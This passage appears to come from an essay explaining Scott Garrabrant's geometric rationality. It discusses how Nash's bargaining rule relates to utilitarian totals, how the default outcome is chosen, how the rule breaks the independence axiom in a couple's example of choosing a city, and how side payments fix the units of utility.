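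In these units, no lottery has a total above 2. If one did, Mia and Leo could raise their total by moving a little probability towards it. When both utilities are close to 1, a small change in their product is almost equal to the change in their sum, so the product would rise too. But the chosen lottery already has the highest product. No lottery gives both of them more than 1 either, because its total would be above 2. Someone who wants the highest total and someone who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible can therefore agree on the same lottery. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, a journal article on Nash's rule, also treats the rule as a compromise between these aims, but proves that it leans towards the total.

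Garrabrant's method needs a zero that is more than a convention. If Z remains the default and the travel agent adds W, which Leo dreads, nothing changes, because neither Mia nor Leo gains from any chance of W. Under zero-one normalization, by contrast, replacing Z with W reversed the ranking of X and Y. But if W also becomes the default, the outcome if they can't agree, Leo gains 6.3 from X and 7 from Y on his old scale, and choosing X for certain gives the highest product of their gains. Mia then has a reason to threaten him with W. Garrabrant suggests that the default should be achievable and that everyone should be able to do at least as well as it at the same time, but this leaves many possible defaults.

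The pair also no longer has a VNM utility function. The product of gains is 0.3 for X, 0.4 for Y and about 0.46 for the lottery, so the pair prefers the lottery to either of its prizes, which violates the independence axiom. Garrabrant accepts this consequence and rejects the axiom in *Geometric Rationality*, the series that began with this post.

His example is a couple choosing a city. The husband prefers Boston more strongly than the wife prefers Atlanta, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. Then they learn that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would like California far more than Boston, and she finds the two about equally good. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because he already does so well in the likelier case. The chance of moving to California has reversed their choice between Atlanta and Boston.

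Garrabrant argues that if the job falls through, the couple won't regret the plan or pay to switch to Boston, because they judge the plan by what it gives each of them across all the possibilities, including those that didn't happen. A commenter asked why the husband shouldn't take Boston and compensate his wife, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant had assumed that no efficient compensation was possible. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a post from December 2025, continues this work by building up such an agent step by step.

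The units are easier to find when people can compensate each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a later post, calls maximizing total utility, taken literally, a type error. But if everyone has enough of some resource, such as money, to pay for any change in the decision, then under Nash's rule they maximize the total gain measured in that resource and split it equally. The unit then comes from the payments, so a ducat counts the same whether it goes to Bernoulli's pauper or to his rich man.
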